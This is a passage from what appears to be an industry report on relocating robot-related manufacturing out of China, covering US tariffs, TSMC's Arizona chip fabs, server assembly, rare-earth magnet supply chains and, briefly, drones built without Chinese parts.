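| April 2025 | up to 145% |
| May 2025 | 30% |
| November 2025 | 20% |
| 24 February 2026 | 10% |
| 24 July 2026 | 12.5% |
| Early 2027 (proposed) | up to 20% |

Based on the elasticity estimates, a tariff close to the April 2025 rate would halve imports within a year, but that rate lasted about five weeks.

The first change of 2026 came on 20 February, when the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use the emergency law to impose tariffs. The ruling struck down rates of 10 to 50 per cent on nearly all of America's trading partners, covering $1.2 trillion of imports, according to York and Durante of the Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington. Four days later the government imposed a 10 per cent tariff under a different law, which allowed it for only 150 days.

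When that ran out on 24 July, the government replaced it with tariffs on countries it accused of failing to ban goods made with forced labour. China Briefing, a news service for foreign investors, reports that this raised the overall tariff on Chinese goods by 2.5 percentage points. The new tariffs apply to roughly 60 economies and have no legal time limit, according to *Section 301 & 338 Tariffs Replace Less Than 60% of Lost IEEPA Revenue*, an analysis by the budget watchdog CRFB.

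The US is preparing to raise tariffs again. The US Trade Representative, the government's trade office, found that 14 large trading partners had built up excess factory capacity (Gundermann, *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, 2026). On 25 November it proposed further duties, including 20 per cent on Chinese goods, which would bring the total on some of them to 45 per cent (Associated Press, *Trump's latest tariff push*, Marketplace, 2026). A hearing is due on 25 January 2027, so the duties are unlikely to start before February or March. The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January.

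The increase may be smaller than it sounds. The US and Chinese presidents apparently agreed in October 2025 to keep new tariffs on China within a total of 20 per cent, and reaffirmed this in May 2026, according to *Section 301 Tariffs and China* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. With 12.5 per cent already in force, that leaves room for 7.5 points. But the proposed duty could rise to 40 per cent if later talks disappoint the United States, according to the Taiwanese news report *美301產能過剩關稅影響 中國實際稅率可能升至25%* (Newtalk, 2026).

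The table shows general rates, but few importers pay exactly those. Brookings' *The hidden tradeoffs of using Trump’s tariffs as leverage with China* (2026) explains that the total tariff on any product combines measures with different legal bases and exemptions. Steel, for instance, is subject to separate tariffs under a national security law. The government has also investigated robots under the same law, which could lead to a separate rate for them.

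### What importers were paying in September 2026

Newtalk reports that Zhao Wei, chief economist at the Chinese brokerage Shenwan Hongyuan, calculated that US tariffs in September 2026 averaged 19.9 per cent on Chinese goods and 6.5 per cent on all imports. The average was 10.3 per cent for Japan, 7.5 per cent for Germany, 5.9 per cent for South Korea and 3.1 per cent for Mexico. Zhao expects the November proposal to raise the average on Chinese goods to 24 or 25 per cent.

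This pattern of tariffs favours moving production from China to third countries rather than to the United States. On average, a Mexican factory can charge about 16 per cent more than a Chinese one before its American customer is better off buying from China. An American factory can charge about 20 per cent more than a Chinese one, but only 3 per cent more than a Mexican one. Unless American factories can nearly match Mexican costs, most of the production that leaves China because of the tariffs will go elsewhere. The tariffs on Japan and Germany also make it more expensive to build robots in the United States with Japanese and German precision gears, bearings and encoders.

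A company that moves can't be sure its new country will keep its tariff advantage. India's rate fell from 50 per cent under the emergency law to an additional effective rate of 3.6 per cent, according to the Atlantic Council's *A visual guide to the new US tariff wall*. It could rise again, because India is also part of the excess capacity investigation.

After the court ruling, importers that had kept buying from China and paid the emergency tariffs were due refunds, while companies that had spent money on a new factory to avoid the tariffs got none of it back. The government has refunded nearly half of its tariff revenue for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Caixin's *301过剩产能关税落地后，美国整体关税税率如何？* (2026). The next time a president announces a tariff, some companies will presumably wait for the courts to rule before they look for a factory site.

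### The effect on American factories

President Trump has promised that the tariffs will bring back manufacturing jobs. American factory employment fell during 2025, but that doesn't show what effect the tariffs had, because interest rates, tighter immigration rules and weak demand for some goods affected factories at the same time. Employment might have fallen further without the tariffs.

Forecasts from 2025 are of limited help in judging how tariffs affected manufacturing. In September 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale put the average American tariff at 17.9 per cent, the highest since 1934, according to PYMNTS's *American Consumers Facing Highest Tariff Rate in 90 Years*. The Budget Lab expected the year's tariffs to reduce economic growth by 0.5 percentage points in 2025 and 0.4 points in 2026, and to raise unemployment. Those forecasts cover the whole economy, so manufacturing could have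 grown while other industries shrank. They also include the effects of emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down five months later.

Even a successful policy would have produced few new factories by now. If a company had announced a plant in April 2025, when the tariffs peaked, and built it as fast as LG built its Tennessee plant, it would make its first product in January 2027. That would be 20 months after the tariff rate that prompted the decision ended.

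## Building AI chips and servers in the United States

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Making them in the United States therefore reduces dependence on Taiwan, not China. The move is still a useful comparison for robots, because chipmaking is among the most difficult manufacturing processes that companies have tried to move.

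A chip factory, or fab, spends months building the circuits of AI processors on a thin silicon disc called a wafer. Other fabs, mostly in South Korea, make stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant cuts up the wafer and joins each processor to its memory through very fine wiring. Contract manufacturers then mount the finished chips on boards and build the boards into servers.

Some stages of production have moved faster than others. Contractors shifted the assembly of American servers out of China within a few years. TSMC took four and a half years to get its first Arizona fab into volume production, and it is only starting to build its first packaging plant there. Memory production has moved least. SK Hynix of South Korea, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, plans to package it in Indiana from 2028 but will still make the memory chips in Asia.

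### Arizona from 2020 to 2026

In May 2020 TSMC announced a $12 billion fab in Phoenix that would start production in 2024. Construction began in April 2021. When the first machines arrived in December 2022, TSMC (2022) still expected production to start in 2024 and said a second fab would follow in 2026. In July 2023 it postponed the first fab to 2025, and six months later it postponed the second to 2027 or 2028.

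TSMC blamed delays at its Arizona factory on a shortage of workers who could install chipmaking equipment, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. Arizona's construction unions accused it of looking for cheaper labour, and the two sides reached an agreement in December 2023. TSMC was negotiating for a federal subsidy at the time, so it had a reason to stress its difficulties. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2025 that every step had also needed a permit, and that building had taken at least twice as long as in Taiwan. TSMC had spent $35 million helping to write about 18,000 rules for a kind of factory that local officials had never regulated.

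The fab still reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That was ahead of the revised date and just in time to meet the original one.

Apple was the first customer of TSMC's Arizona plant and is still the largest, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in October 2025, about a year after the plant began volume production. Part of such a gap is the time customers need to qualify their designs on the new line. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the plant is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. One device can contain several of these chips, and Apple hasn't disclosed what share of its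 chips come from Arizona.

The table shows the state of the Arizona plants in December 2026. It draws on the sources already named and on Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025), Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) and Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026). The most recent date for the second fab comes from a Taiwanese report, SETN's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026). In process names such as "3 nm", a smaller number means a newer generation.

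| Plant | Process | Construction began | Equipment arrives | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | April 2021 | December 2022 | late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | by December 2022 | late 2026 | third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and newer | spring 2025 | September 2027 | by 2030 |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm and newer | spring 2026 | no date | 2030 (reported target) |
| Fifth fab | not announced | December 2026 | no date | 2030 (reported target) |
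| First packaging plant | not applicable | spring 2026 | no date | 2028 (reported target) |

The second fab will have taken nearly five years from the start of construction, longer than the first, although TSMC had more experience by then. Much of that time was TSMC's choice, because it decides when to equip a fab based on customers' orders. Builders finished the structure in 2025, but the equipment is only now going in. When demand for AI chips surged, TSMC moved the start of production from 2028 to 2027, as *TSMC speeds up Phoenix chip expansion* (2026) reports.

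Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab generally takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. TSMC can sometimes be faster in Taiwan. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports that in October 2026 the company announced an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. That is less than 21 months after the announcement, though TSMC may have started preparing the site earlier.

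### Engineers, yields and costs

TSMC brought to Arizona a process it already knew and many of the people who knew how to run it. About half of the Arizona plant's 2,200 employees in mid-2024 had come from Taiwan, the *New York Times* reported. TSMC also sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to work in its Taiwanese fabs, many of them for a year or more. Foxconn wanted to transfer staff to India in the same way, but Beijing reportedly stopped it. Taiwan's government did not block TSMC's transfers. TSMC Arizona now has more than 3,500 employees, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*.

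A fab's yield is the share of its chips that work, and it usually starts low and rises as engineers find and fix faults. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business said the Arizona fab's yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. This was the company's own figure, from early production when the fab was making few chips. But Apple, AMD and Nvidia have all since put products into production there, which they would probably not have done if yields were poor.

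Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in the United States have fallen over time. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said in 2022 that it cost about 50 per cent more than in Taiwan. In July 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost between 5 and 20 per cent more. The research firm TechInsights calculated that processing a wafer there cost less than 10 per cent more. It explained that machines, which cost the same everywhere, account for most of the cost of a wafer, and that labour accounts for very little because the fab is so automated. Buildings are much more expensive in Arizona, which may be why Chang's estimate was so high.

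TSMC's accounts also suggest a modest premium. The company expects its new foreign fabs, including those in Japan and Germany, to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later. Its gross margin was 67.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Customers also bear some of the cost, because TSMC's prices depend partly on where it makes the chips (SETN's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026)).

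### Subsidies and chip tariffs

The federal government agreed in 2024 to give TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking. TSMC was then planning to spend $65 billion on three fabs, so the grants would cover about a tenth of the cost. A tax credit that refunded 25 per cent of qualifying investment was potentially worth more, and Congress raised the rate to 35 per cent in 2025.

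TSMC's planned investment grew to $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the latest increase to a trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026. Under the deal, a Taiwanese company building an American fab can import 2.5 times the fab's planned output free of chip tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times its output afterwards. Also in January 2026, the United States put a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips but exempted those used in American data centres.

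Wei instead told investors that the increase was due to strong demand from American customers. Each side had an interest in its own explanation, but Wei's fits the timing better, because TSMC was building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan at the same time, and American tariffs gave it no reason to expand there.

These totals are plans with no firm schedule. At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on 4 December 2026, President Trump said the investment was $365 billion, and TSMC clarified that it was still $265 billion.

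### Kumamoto and building times

TSMC's first Japanese fab, in Kumamoto, took about two years and eight months from the start of construction to volume production, compared with roughly three and a half years in Arizona. TSMC announced the fab with Sony in late 2021, started building in April 2022 with crews working around the clock, and reached volume production in December 2024. Japan's government agreed to pay up to 476 billion yen, around 40 per cent of the cost.

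The comparison somewhat favors Japan, because the Kumamoto fab makes much older and simpler kinds of chip for cameras and cars. Its location was also easier, because the surrounding region has made chips for decades and Sony, the main customer, has a factory nearby. A second Kumamoto fab should allow a fairer comparison with Arizona, because TSMC has since decided to make 3 nm chips there, with production due in 2028.

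Data on other fabs also suggest that the United States builds slowly. In *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), VerWey compared about 635 fabs built worldwide between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to production was 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the United States. American projects also became slower, averaging 918 days in the 2010s, while Chinese ones averaged 675. Exyte, a German company that builds fabs, estimates a wider gap, with typical construction times of 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan.

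On these figures, building in the United States adds between eight months and a year and a half. That delay matters, but it is only a small part of a ten-year estimate. The delay may be shorter for robot parts, because a gear factory doesn't need the ultra-clean rooms or large stocks of hazardous chemicals that make fabs slow to approve and build.

### What still crosses the Pacific

The Blackwell wafer that Nvidia presented in Phoenix still needed packaging before it could be used. AI processors need a kind of packaging that TSMC calls CoWoS, which places the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a layer of silicon wiring. TSMC had no plant for this in the United States, so it had to send the wafers to Taiwan, where the memory stacks arrived from South Korea. The finished chips then went to server factories, many of them in Taiwan or Mexico, before returning to the United States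 inside servers.

Packaging would be a bottleneck even if all of it stayed in Taiwan. Wei told investors in July 2026 that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and that he would welcome help from a rival technology, Intel's EMIB. TSMC is adding most of its new capacity around Chiayi in southern Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes sugarcane fields there turning into one of the world's largest packaging bases, and The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* reports plans for three more plants. Building in Taiwan can be slow too. TrendForce (2025) reports that archaeological remains delayed one of the Chiayi plants so long that the next one overtook it.

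TSMC was reportedly planning to convert part of its existing Arizona campus to packaging because a new site would take too long. The American packaging company Amkor is building a plant nearby and expects to start production in early 2028. If both projects stay on schedule, American-made AI processors will no longer have to be sent to Taiwan for packaging about three years after the first fab started volume production.

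TSMC also ships supplies from Taiwan to the United States. Wei said in the same January 2025 speech that some chemicals cost five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. The company found it cheaper to ship sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and take it to Phoenix by lorry.

The newest processes will stay in Taiwan longer. TSMC introduces each one there so that production engineers can work closely with its researchers. It began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan in late 2022, nearly five years before it expects to make them in Arizona. According to the City of Phoenix, about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity for 2 nm and newer chips will be in Arizona once the company has built all the fabs it has announced. The first-unit date for advanced chips has passed, but TSMC's current plans don't include a half-output date for its production as a whole.

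### How server assembly left China

A server factory installs processors, memory, power supplies and cooling equipment on boards and in metal cases, then tests the finished machines. The work takes skill, especially for AI servers, which can fill a rack weighing more than a tonne. But the contractor running the factory buys the parts that are difficult to make, much as the Taiwanese notebook makers did.

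Those Taiwanese companies, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, build most servers for American companies. Before 2018 they did much of this work in China, especially on circuit boards. The United States put a 10 per cent tariff on Chinese servers and many of their parts in September 2018 and raised it to 25 per cent the following May. Cloud companies also worried about the security of boards made in China. The contractors already had factories in Mexico and Taiwan, so they expanded those.

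By 2024 Mexico supplied roughly 60 per cent of US server imports and Taiwan about 30 per cent, according to analysts at the investment firm Bernstein. China and all other countries together supplied at most a tenth. Taiwan's exports to the United States rose from about $40 billion in 2018 to $198 billion in 2025, and servers accounted for much of the increase.

Very little of this production was ever in China. Demand for AI servers grew rapidly after 2022, and contractors built the new capacity in Mexico and Taiwan from the start. The figures also overstate how much of the work happens in Mexico, because they include the full value of processors made in Taiwan.

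Assembly in the United States has started quickly too. Apple announced in February 2025 that it would make servers in Houston with Foxconn, and the first ones shipped eight months later, in October. In April 2025 Nvidia said that Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in Fort Worth would build its AI computers, and that mass production would ramp up in 12 to 15 months. These times are close to the seven months Samsung took for washing machines in South Carolina and Boston Consulting Group's figure of 12 to 24 months for moving assembly in general.

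### One rich supplier or many small ones

Robot makers should be able to move final assembly about as fast as server makers did. The computers, which make up about 10 to 15 per cent of a robot's parts cost, shouldn't delay the move. Nvidia's Jetson modules use ordinary memory instead of stacked high-bandwidth memory, so robot makers don't have to wait for CoWoS packaging plants in Arizona.

TSMC's experience is less encouraging about the remaining parts, although most of them are much easier to make than an AI chip. TSMC could decide on its own to move because it controlled the process and had the engineers. It also had $110 billion in cash and marketable securities in mid-2026, and its customers included some of the richest companies in the world. An actuator, by contrast, needs gears, bearings, magnets and encoders from separate makers, each of which has to decide whether to build a plant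 for robot companies that order in the hundreds or thousands.

Whether a supplier can afford to move also depends on its profit margin. TSMC's operating margin was about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, so it could easily absorb a loss of four percentage points from its foreign fabs. The same loss would take most of the profit of a supplier earning 5 per cent, as the Taiwanese notebook makers did. Such a supplier would need higher prices, a subsidy or a guaranteed order before it moved.

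Nikkei Asia reported in 2024 that at least five suppliers to TSMC's new Arizona fabs, including the chemical makers LCY and Solvay, had postponed or scaled back their plants there because construction had become more expensive and the fabs were not yet buying enough to keep the plants busy. TSMC could import its acid instead, at a small cost compared with the value of its chips. A robot maker can also import cheap parts such as screws, but importing the magnets and gears would leave it dependent on the suppliers it was trying to replace.

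## Rare-earth magnets outside China

The longest estimates for moving robot production out of China are for magnets, at five to nearly 20 years. Japan and the United States have already tried to reduce their dependence on Chinese magnet materials. Japan started in 2010, and the United States began rebuilding its own industry in earnest around 2020.

### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. The magnets in robot motors are mostly iron, with a little boron and about 30 per cent rare earths by weight, mainly neodymium and praseodymium. The production stages below follow *Rare Earth Elements* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

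A mine crushes the ore, concentrates the grains that contain rare earths and dissolves them to make a mixed compound. A refinery then separates the elements. It mixes a solution of the compound with a solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour, lets the liquids settle, and repeats the process. If each stage improves the ratio of two elements by a factor of 1.5, it takes 17 stages to get from equal amounts to about 1,000 to 1 (1.5^17 ≈ 985). Real refineries need dozens to hundreds of stages because they separate several elements.

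Refineries sell the separated elements as oxides. Another plant turns these into metal, usually by passing electricity through molten salt. A magnet maker melts the metal with iron and boron, casts the alloy into thin flakes and mills them to a fine powder. It presses the powder in a strong magnetic field to align the grains, then heats it until they fuse, which is called sintering. The last steps are cutting, coating and magnetising.

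China's share is largest at the later stages:

| Stage | China's share of world output |
|---|---|
| Mining, all rare earths (2025) | 69% |
| Mining, the four magnet elements (2024) | 60% |
| Refining, the four magnet elements (2024) | 91% |
| Refining, heavy rare earths only | over 99% |
| Sintered neodymium magnets (2024) | 94% |

The first figure is from Andaman Partners' *Rare Earths Remain a China-Controlled Supply Chain Despite Diversification Efforts* (2026), and the one for heavy rare earths is from Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China’s latest rare earth export restrictions*. The others are from the IEA.

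The heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium are the hardest to replace. A hot neodymium magnet can permanently lose strength when the motor's coils produce a field that opposes its own, and small amounts of these elements help prevent this. They make up 8.5 to 11 per cent of the magnets in high-performance electric cars. China and neighbouring Myanmar mine about 83 per cent of the world's supply, much of it from clay deposits, while the big American and Australian mines contain mostly light rare earths. Separating the heavy elements can also take up to 40 times as many stages as separating the light ones.

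Magnet makers outside China also have trouble buying equipment. The IEA finds that non-Chinese equipment for making metal, alloy and magnets can cost 5 to 12 times as much as Chinese equipment and often takes two to three times as long to arrive. Only one company outside China sells equipment for coating magnets with heavy rare earths and diffusing these elements inwards, a method that reduces the amount needed. China has restricted exports of much of this technology since December 2023. Even with the right furnace, a new producer has to learn by trial and error how to sinter magnets that meet a customer's specifications.

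### How the United States lost the industry

General Motors and Sumitomo Special Metals of Japan independently developed neodymium magnets in the early 1980s. GM set up a business called Magnequench to make them in Anderson, Indiana. In 1995 it sold Magnequench for about $70 million to an investment group that included two Chinese companies with ties to the state. The new owners moved production to China and closed the Anderson plant in the early 2000s. In 2003 they also closed a sintered magnet plant in Valparaiso, Indiana.

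The Mountain Pass mine in California, once the world's main source of rare earths, stopped mining ore in 2002 after waste-water leaks and years of cheap Chinese competition. Japan kept its magnet industry longer. In 2005 it made nearly half of the world's sintered magnets and China made about half, but by 2024 Japan's share had fallen to around 5 per cent.

### Japan's fifteen years

In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near disputed islands. Japan detained the captain, and China cut off rare-earth exports to Japan for two months. Japan responded with a package worth just over $1 billion, as Davis and Notoya recount in *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China*.

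Japan's most important investment was in Lynas, an Australian company that was short of money to expand a refinery in Malaysia. In 2011 Japan's state minerals agency, JOGMEC, and the trading company Sojitz provided $250 million in loans and equity in return for long-term supplies. Local opposition and lawsuits over radioactive waste delayed the refinery by months, but Sojitz received its first large shipments in 2012. The refinery was the only large rare-earth separation plant outside China until 2025.

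JOGMEC also built up stockpiles, and in 2025 it helped finance a French refiner, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026). The government paid for programmes to redesign motors for cars, industrial equipment and disk drives. The IEA credits these programmes with much of the fall in Japan's total rare-earth demand, which is still nearly 30 per cent below its 2010 level.

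The table gives published estimates of Japan's dependence on China. They come from Davis and Notoya, TrendForce's *Japan Reportedly Develops Tech to Cut Heavy Rare Earth Use*, Argus Media, the World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (2023), and Maekawa and Inajima's *Japan leans more on China for rare earths despite lower imports*.

| Date | Share from China | What it covers |
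|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 90% or more | imports, industry estimates |
| 2018 | about 50% | metals only |
| 2022 | over two-thirds | imports, customs data |
| 2023 | 60% | overall dependence |
| 2024 | 63% | metals only |
| 2025 | 60–70% | imports, industry estimates |
| January 2026 | 76% | imports, customs data |

Only rows that use the same measure can be compared. The industry estimates fell clearly between 2010 and 2025, but the share for metals rose between 2018 and 2024, and the share in the customs data also appears to have risen since 2022. Japan therefore probably made most of its progress in the early years and has since lost some of it. The January 2026 figure was 3.4 percentage points higher than a year earlier, though it covers a single month and monthly imports fluctuate a lot.

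These percentages understate what Japan achieved, because its demand has also fallen. If demand is down 30 per cent and China's share has dropped from 90 per cent to between 60 and 76, Japan now buys 40 to 55 per cent less from China than in 2010. By that rough measure, Japan has about halved its dependence on China in fifteen years, with modest public spending.

Japan made almost no progress on heavy rare earths. TrendForce cites trade ministry data showing that Japan still relied on China for all of them, though Sojitz began importing ingredients for heat-resistant magnets from Lynas in October 2025. The magnet makers Proterial, Shin-Etsu and TDK all depend on Chinese materials, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence. Sojitz's chief executive, Kosuke Uemura, told Davis and Notoya that the cost gap with Chinese producers was "absolutely unbridgeable" without public support.

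China exploited the remaining dependence in January 2026, when it tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses. Japan's prime minister had angered Beijing the previous November with remarks about a conflict over Taiwan. China's rare-earth exports to Japan were 88 per cent lower in March than a year earlier and 82 per cent lower in April, according to a Nikkei analysis cited in Washinmura's *China's Rare Earth Exports Stall, Japan Scrambles for Alternatives* (2026).

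### China's export licences

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring a licence for each export, to any country, of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and of magnets containing them. The commerce ministry said the rule was meant to protect national security and meet international obligations to prevent weapons proliferation. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe had to stop production lines.

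Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that month that the controls had affected Optimus, whose arm actuators contain these magnets. He said that Tesla was seeking a licence and that China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use. Tesla missed its goal of building several thousand robots in 2025. The licences were probably only part of the reason, because The Information reported in October that Tesla was also having trouble with the robot's hands and forearms.

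In October 2025 China announced much broader controls. They added five elements, including holmium, which magnet makers had begun to use in place of elements that were already restricted. They also required licences for some products made abroad with Chinese rare earths or technology, a rule that could have covered a robot built in Texas. China suspended these controls for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with the United States. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

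China never suspended the April 2025 licences (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). Its magnet exports reached record levels in the first half of 2026, but Hsiao's *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (2026) finds that Beijing was still holding back supplies to the United States. So a robot maker can usually get magnets but can't count on getting the next shipment.

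### Mountain Pass and Texas

Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine when China's 2010 restrictions pushed some rare-earth prices up as much as tenfold. It borrowed heavily to expand, and went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. MP Materials bought the mine in 2017.

For several years MP sent its concentrated ore to China for refining, so the American mine did little to reduce dependence on China. MP started separating neodymium and praseodymium itself in 2023 and stopped shipping to China in April 2025. In the third quarter of 2025 it produced 721 tonnes of the combined oxide, or about 2,900 tonnes a year, roughly half the 6,000 tonnes a year it had planned. The United States mined 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025 but is still at an early stage in refining, according to Mining Technology.

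MP announced a magnet factory in Fort Worth, Texas, in December 2021, with General Motors as its first customer. It said it would make magnets there by 2025, and it did. The factory's original capacity was 1,000 tonnes of magnets a year, which MP later decided to raise to 3,000.

In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of MP's shares and lend it $150 million to separate heavy rare earths. It also guaranteed a price of $110 per kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium oxide for ten years, almost twice the market price at the time. When the market price is below $110, the government pays MP the difference. MP agreed to build a second, larger Texas factory, called 10X, and the department guaranteed buyers for all the factory's magnets for ten years. The factory should start production in 2028 and bring MP's total capacity to 10,000 tonnes.

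The IEA expects Fort Worth to produce 2,100 tonnes a year in 2035 and 10X to produce 4,900, exactly 70 per cent of their planned capacities. The agency was therefore probably applying a standard discount for new plants rather than judging MP in particular. MP's finances have improved, with an unexpected adjusted profit in its latest quarter (Lazenby, 2026, *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit*).

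Fort Worth took about four years from announcement to first production, and 10X should take about three. Morgan Stanley's figure of nearly 20 years is therefore far too long for a magnet factory, and also too long for a typical new mine, which the IEA says takes about eight years. SemiAnalysis's five to ten years for high-volume production looks about right, since 10X is due to open roughly seven years after MP announced its first factory.

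Replacing China for all users will take longer. The IEA estimates that all the magnet projects announced outside China by early 2026 would together make about 57,000 tonnes of magnets in 2035, containing 18,000 tonnes of rare earths. It expects demand for magnet rare earths outside China to grow by half, from about 40,000 tonnes to roughly 60,000. Even if they all succeed, these projects will supply only about 30 per cent of that demand, so on current plans the half-output date for magnets as a whole is after 2035.

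### How many robots the magnets would supply

Robots need only a small part of this total. Chinese brokerages commonly estimate that an Optimus contains about 3.5 kilograms of neodymium magnets, which is within the IEA's range of two to four kilograms for an electric car's drive motor. Ignoring the hands, this estimate would mean 125 grams for each of the robot's 28 body actuators.

| Annual magnet output | Robots at 3.5 kg each |
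|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes (Fort Worth's original capacity) | about 290,000 |
| 7,000 tonnes (IEA estimate for both Texas factories in 2035) | 2 million |
| 10,000 tonnes (planned capacity of both) | about 2.9 million |

Companies outside China shipped at most about 1,200 humanoids in the first half of 2026, which would have contained about four tonnes of magnets. Cars and weapons will take most of MP's output, but even 5 per cent of the IEA's 7,000 tonnes would be enough for 100,000 robots a year. American humanoid makers could therefore switch to non-Chinese magnets years before the car industry, if a supplier were willing to make the shapes and grades they need in small batches.

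Heavy rare earths could run short sooner. MP plans to separate about 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year. At the concentrations used in electric-car magnets, that would be enough for roughly 1,800 to 2,400 tonnes of magnets, or 500,000 to 700,000 robots if all of it went into robots.

### What guaranteed prices can do

Governments and customers can speed up this build-out by paying more. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank, cites IEA figures showing that dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Such prices should attract new refiners, but Molycorp also expanded when prices were high and went bankrupt when they fell. China is large enough to push prices down again, so a ten-year guarantee is worth more to an investor than a high price today.

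Robot makers could easily afford the guaranteed price. The magnets in an Optimus contain about 1.1 kilograms of rare earths, which take about 1.3 kilograms of oxide to make. If all of that oxide were neodymium and praseodymium, paying $110 per kilogram instead of about $60 would add around $65 to the robot's $46,000 parts cost. Magnets made outside China will add more than this, because the factories that make them are also more expensive to build and run.

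Money can't shorten every step, though. Companies opening new plants still have to wait for machines and learn to use them, and Beijing can lengthen the wait. On 22 June 2026 it put MP and another magnet company, USA Rare Earth, on its export control list, in retaliation for an American list of Chinese military companies. In *China Hits Back*, Shanghai Metals Market expects the move to delay American rare-earth projects and raise their costs.

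### Motors with fewer rare earths or none

Robot makers could also use ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths and are made of iron oxide and other cheap materials. Their energy product, a standard measure of magnetic strength, is about a tenth of a neodymium magnet's. Since the energy product rises with the square of the magnet's field, the field is about a third as strong.

A motor's torque depends on that field multiplied by the current in the coils. With ferrite magnets, an otherwise unchanged motor would need about three times the current for the same torque and would produce about ten times the heat. The alternative is a motor roughly three times as large. Shaping the rotor to concentrate the field can recover some of the loss, but a robot's arm would still be much heavier and would need larger shoulder motors to lift it. Motors without permanent magnets have a similar weight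 disadvantage and are more practical in factory machines bolted to the floor.

Iron nitride magnets contain no rare earths and could in theory be nearly as strong as neodymium magnets. The American company Niron Magnetics is building a factory in Minnesota to make them, but the IEA describes the technology as between the laboratory and pilot stages, with unproven durability and limited heat resistance.

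Neodymium magnets without the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium are much closer to practical use. Honda used them in a hybrid car's motor in 2016. They keep most of their strength but tolerate less heat, so a robot's motors would have to run cooler. Strain-wave gears would help, because the motors would then need less current. Unitree's simple gearboxes and large, hot motors suit a company that can buy Chinese magnets, but an American company might do better to buy Japanese gears and use smaller magnets without heavy rare earths.

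## Drones built without Chinese parts

Small drones use many of the same parts as robots, including magnets, motors, batteries and control boards. Ukraine and the United States have both tried to build drones without Chinese parts. Ukraine replaced them gradually while fighting a war, whereas the United States relied mainly on purchasing bans and import rules.

Both countries mostly want FPV (first-person view) drones, small four-propeller aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Many carry explosives and fly only once. A flight controller measures the drone's tilt many times a second and calculates how fast each propeller should turn. Electronic speed controllers then switch the battery's current through the motor coils, as the drive does in a robot's joint.

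The Chinese company DJI largely created the consumer drone market. Before it launched the Phantom in 2013, a good drone cost around $20,000, and the cheaper kits often crashed. Reyk Knuhtsen of SemiAnalysis says in Schneider's *The Robots Are Here* that the Phantom flew for as little as ten minutes but cost a fraction of the price. DJI's revenue rose from about $4 million to about $130 million, and it spent the money on better and cheaper models. It now has about 70 per cent of the market.

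### Ukraine's parts makers

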